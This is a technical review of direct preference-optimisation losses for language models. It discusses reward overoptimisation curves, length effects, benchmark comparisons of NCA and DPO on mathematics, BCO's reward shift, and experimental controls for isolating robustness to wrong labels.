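A model's quality can fall while its training loss improves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in RLHF, using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model, and tracked the policy's gold score. The score followed a predictable curve as the policy moved away from its starting point.

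In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one pass through the data and again at the end.

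Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Settings that allowed a large KL divergence reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data. The win rate fell less under IPO than under DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model it fell little or not at all. IPO also ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β.

IPO's lower KL is notable because the paper's version of the loss, (βh − 1)², sets a target margin of 1/β, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' version. A developer who takes β from one paper and uses it with the other's loss could double or halve the target without noticing.

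Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the formula from the earlier work on RLHF,

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises until log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. It fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The evidence for a hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

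Memorising repeated labels can't explain the decline, because the models hadn't yet finished one pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness described earlier, that these losses barely constrain the probability of unseen answers. They demonstrated this by training a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to paths that weren't in the data, so IPO's finite target didn't prevent this.

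The experiment stopped after one pass, so it doesn't test the effect of training with IPO on the same wrong label ten times. Even within that one pass, it shows that early stopping matters for IPO as well, at least for the smaller models. Preference accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the implicit rewards and the win rate under any of the three losses.

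Length explains only part of the decline. The implicit rewards of the 1-billion-parameter model tracked answer length most closely, and a tighter KL budget strengthened that link at every model size. A length penalty changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence, but it didn't stop the win rate from falling and might have made the decline worse.

### Falling probabilities and NCA's results on mathematics

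During DPO training the probability of the chosen answers often falls, which NCA's loss was meant to prevent. But in the summarisation experiments, the win rate rose as the chosen summaries became less likely, and dropped only once their probability had fallen a long way. A post has many good summaries, so a model can improve by shifting probability to good summaries that aren't in the dataset.

Mathematics problems leave less freedom in how to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues tested both losses on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired reasoning steps and solutions, training on pairs with β = 0.1. The table shows percentage scores on five of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight. SVAMP, ASDiv and GSM-Plus contain mathematical word problems, MATH contains harder problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

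| Model and loss | SVAMP | ASDiv | GSM-Plus | MATH | HumanEval | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 26.9 | 35.8 | 28.5 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 34.1 | 46.1 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B, NCA | 65.3 | 74.3 | 32.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, before | 85.9 | 87.5 | 57.6 | 40.1 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, DPO | 67.3 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
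| Mixtral-8×7B, NCA | 86.8 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

NCA's advantage is much larger on these benchmarks than on general instructions, and a judge's preferences can't explain it because the benchmarks have correct answers. But with the 7B model, nearly all of NCA's lead comes from the three sets of word problems, and DPO did better on HumanEval.

Results from the two models also suggest that NCA gains partly by imitating the chosen solutions. Chen and colleagues had already fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's chosen solutions, and NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points. The smaller model, which skipped that step, gained 11.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solutions might have given it much of the same gain. With the larger model, NCA's main benefit was avoiding the damage that DPO caused, and a larger β might have reduced that damage too.

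None of this is evidence that NCA is robust to wrong labels. In mathematics the chosen solution is often known to be correct, so it makes sense to keep its probability high. If annotators had often chosen the worse answer, raising its probability would be harmful. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning tasks with high-quality solutions, and suggest that DPO may suit tasks where the labels record only relative preferences.

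### BCO and the reward shift

In a 2024 preprint, Jung and colleagues tested whether BCO works on ordinary preference pairs. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogues and on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as judge and β = 0.1 throughout. On Anthropic's data, KTO improved the win rate over the starting model by about half as much as DPO. The plain classifier, without the reward shift δ, also did worse than DPO.

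Adding the shift raised the classifier's win rate for both models on both datasets. With the shift, the classifier beat DPO in two of the four combinations (StableLM on Anthropic's data and Mistral on UltraFeedback). Jung and colleagues describe the overall result as on par with DPO and KTO.

The result fits the earlier calculation that BCO with the shift behaves much like DPO with β halved. The shift may help by letting the model move further from the reference policy than the plain classifier does, even if it handles wrong labels no better.

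In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data by giving a thumbs-up to the GPT-3.5 answers in UltraFeedback that had the top helpfulness score of 5. They trained StableLM on these labels and measured its win rate against GPT-3.5's answers. The plain classifier won 12.18 per cent of comparisons. The win rate rose to 13.75 per cent with the shift, 14.84 per cent with weights that correct for different mixes of prompts, and 16.16 per cent with both.

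The preprint gives two different sets of figures for the improvement from estimating the weights with several classifiers instead of one. In its table, the win rate rises from 14.60 to 16.16 per cent, but in its text it rises from 21.59 to 25.09 per cent. The ACL version of BCO omits the weights, so a developer who follows it shouldn't expect the 16.16 per cent figure to apply.

### Separating the causes of a higher win rate

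A loss can win on unaltered data because it is robust to wrong labels, but also because its β happens to suit the dataset, the model trained with it gives longer answers, or its developers tuned it more carefully. These comparisons control for some of the other causes, but never all.

Regularisation is the easiest to check. Researchers can train each loss at many values of β and compare win rates at the same KL divergence. The experiments of Rafailov and colleagues allow this comparison, but the BCO preprint and the mathematics test do not, because each used a single shared β.

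Jung and colleagues told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdicts, but it may not have followed that instruction fully. Reporting answer lengths and comparing answers of similar length would be a more convincing control.

On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues also tried more settings for their own methods (eight values of β and five of α) than for IPO and KTO (five values of β). Even with an equal number of trials, a comparison can favour one loss if the grid includes a good value for it but misses the best value for another.

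To isolate resistance to noise, researchers would also need to know which labels are incorrect. They could ask experts to recheck a random sample of the training pairs, then compare each loss's margins on the correct and incorrect labels at the same KL divergence. A loss that resists noise should fit the correct labels about as well as DPO while fitting fewer of the incorrect ones.
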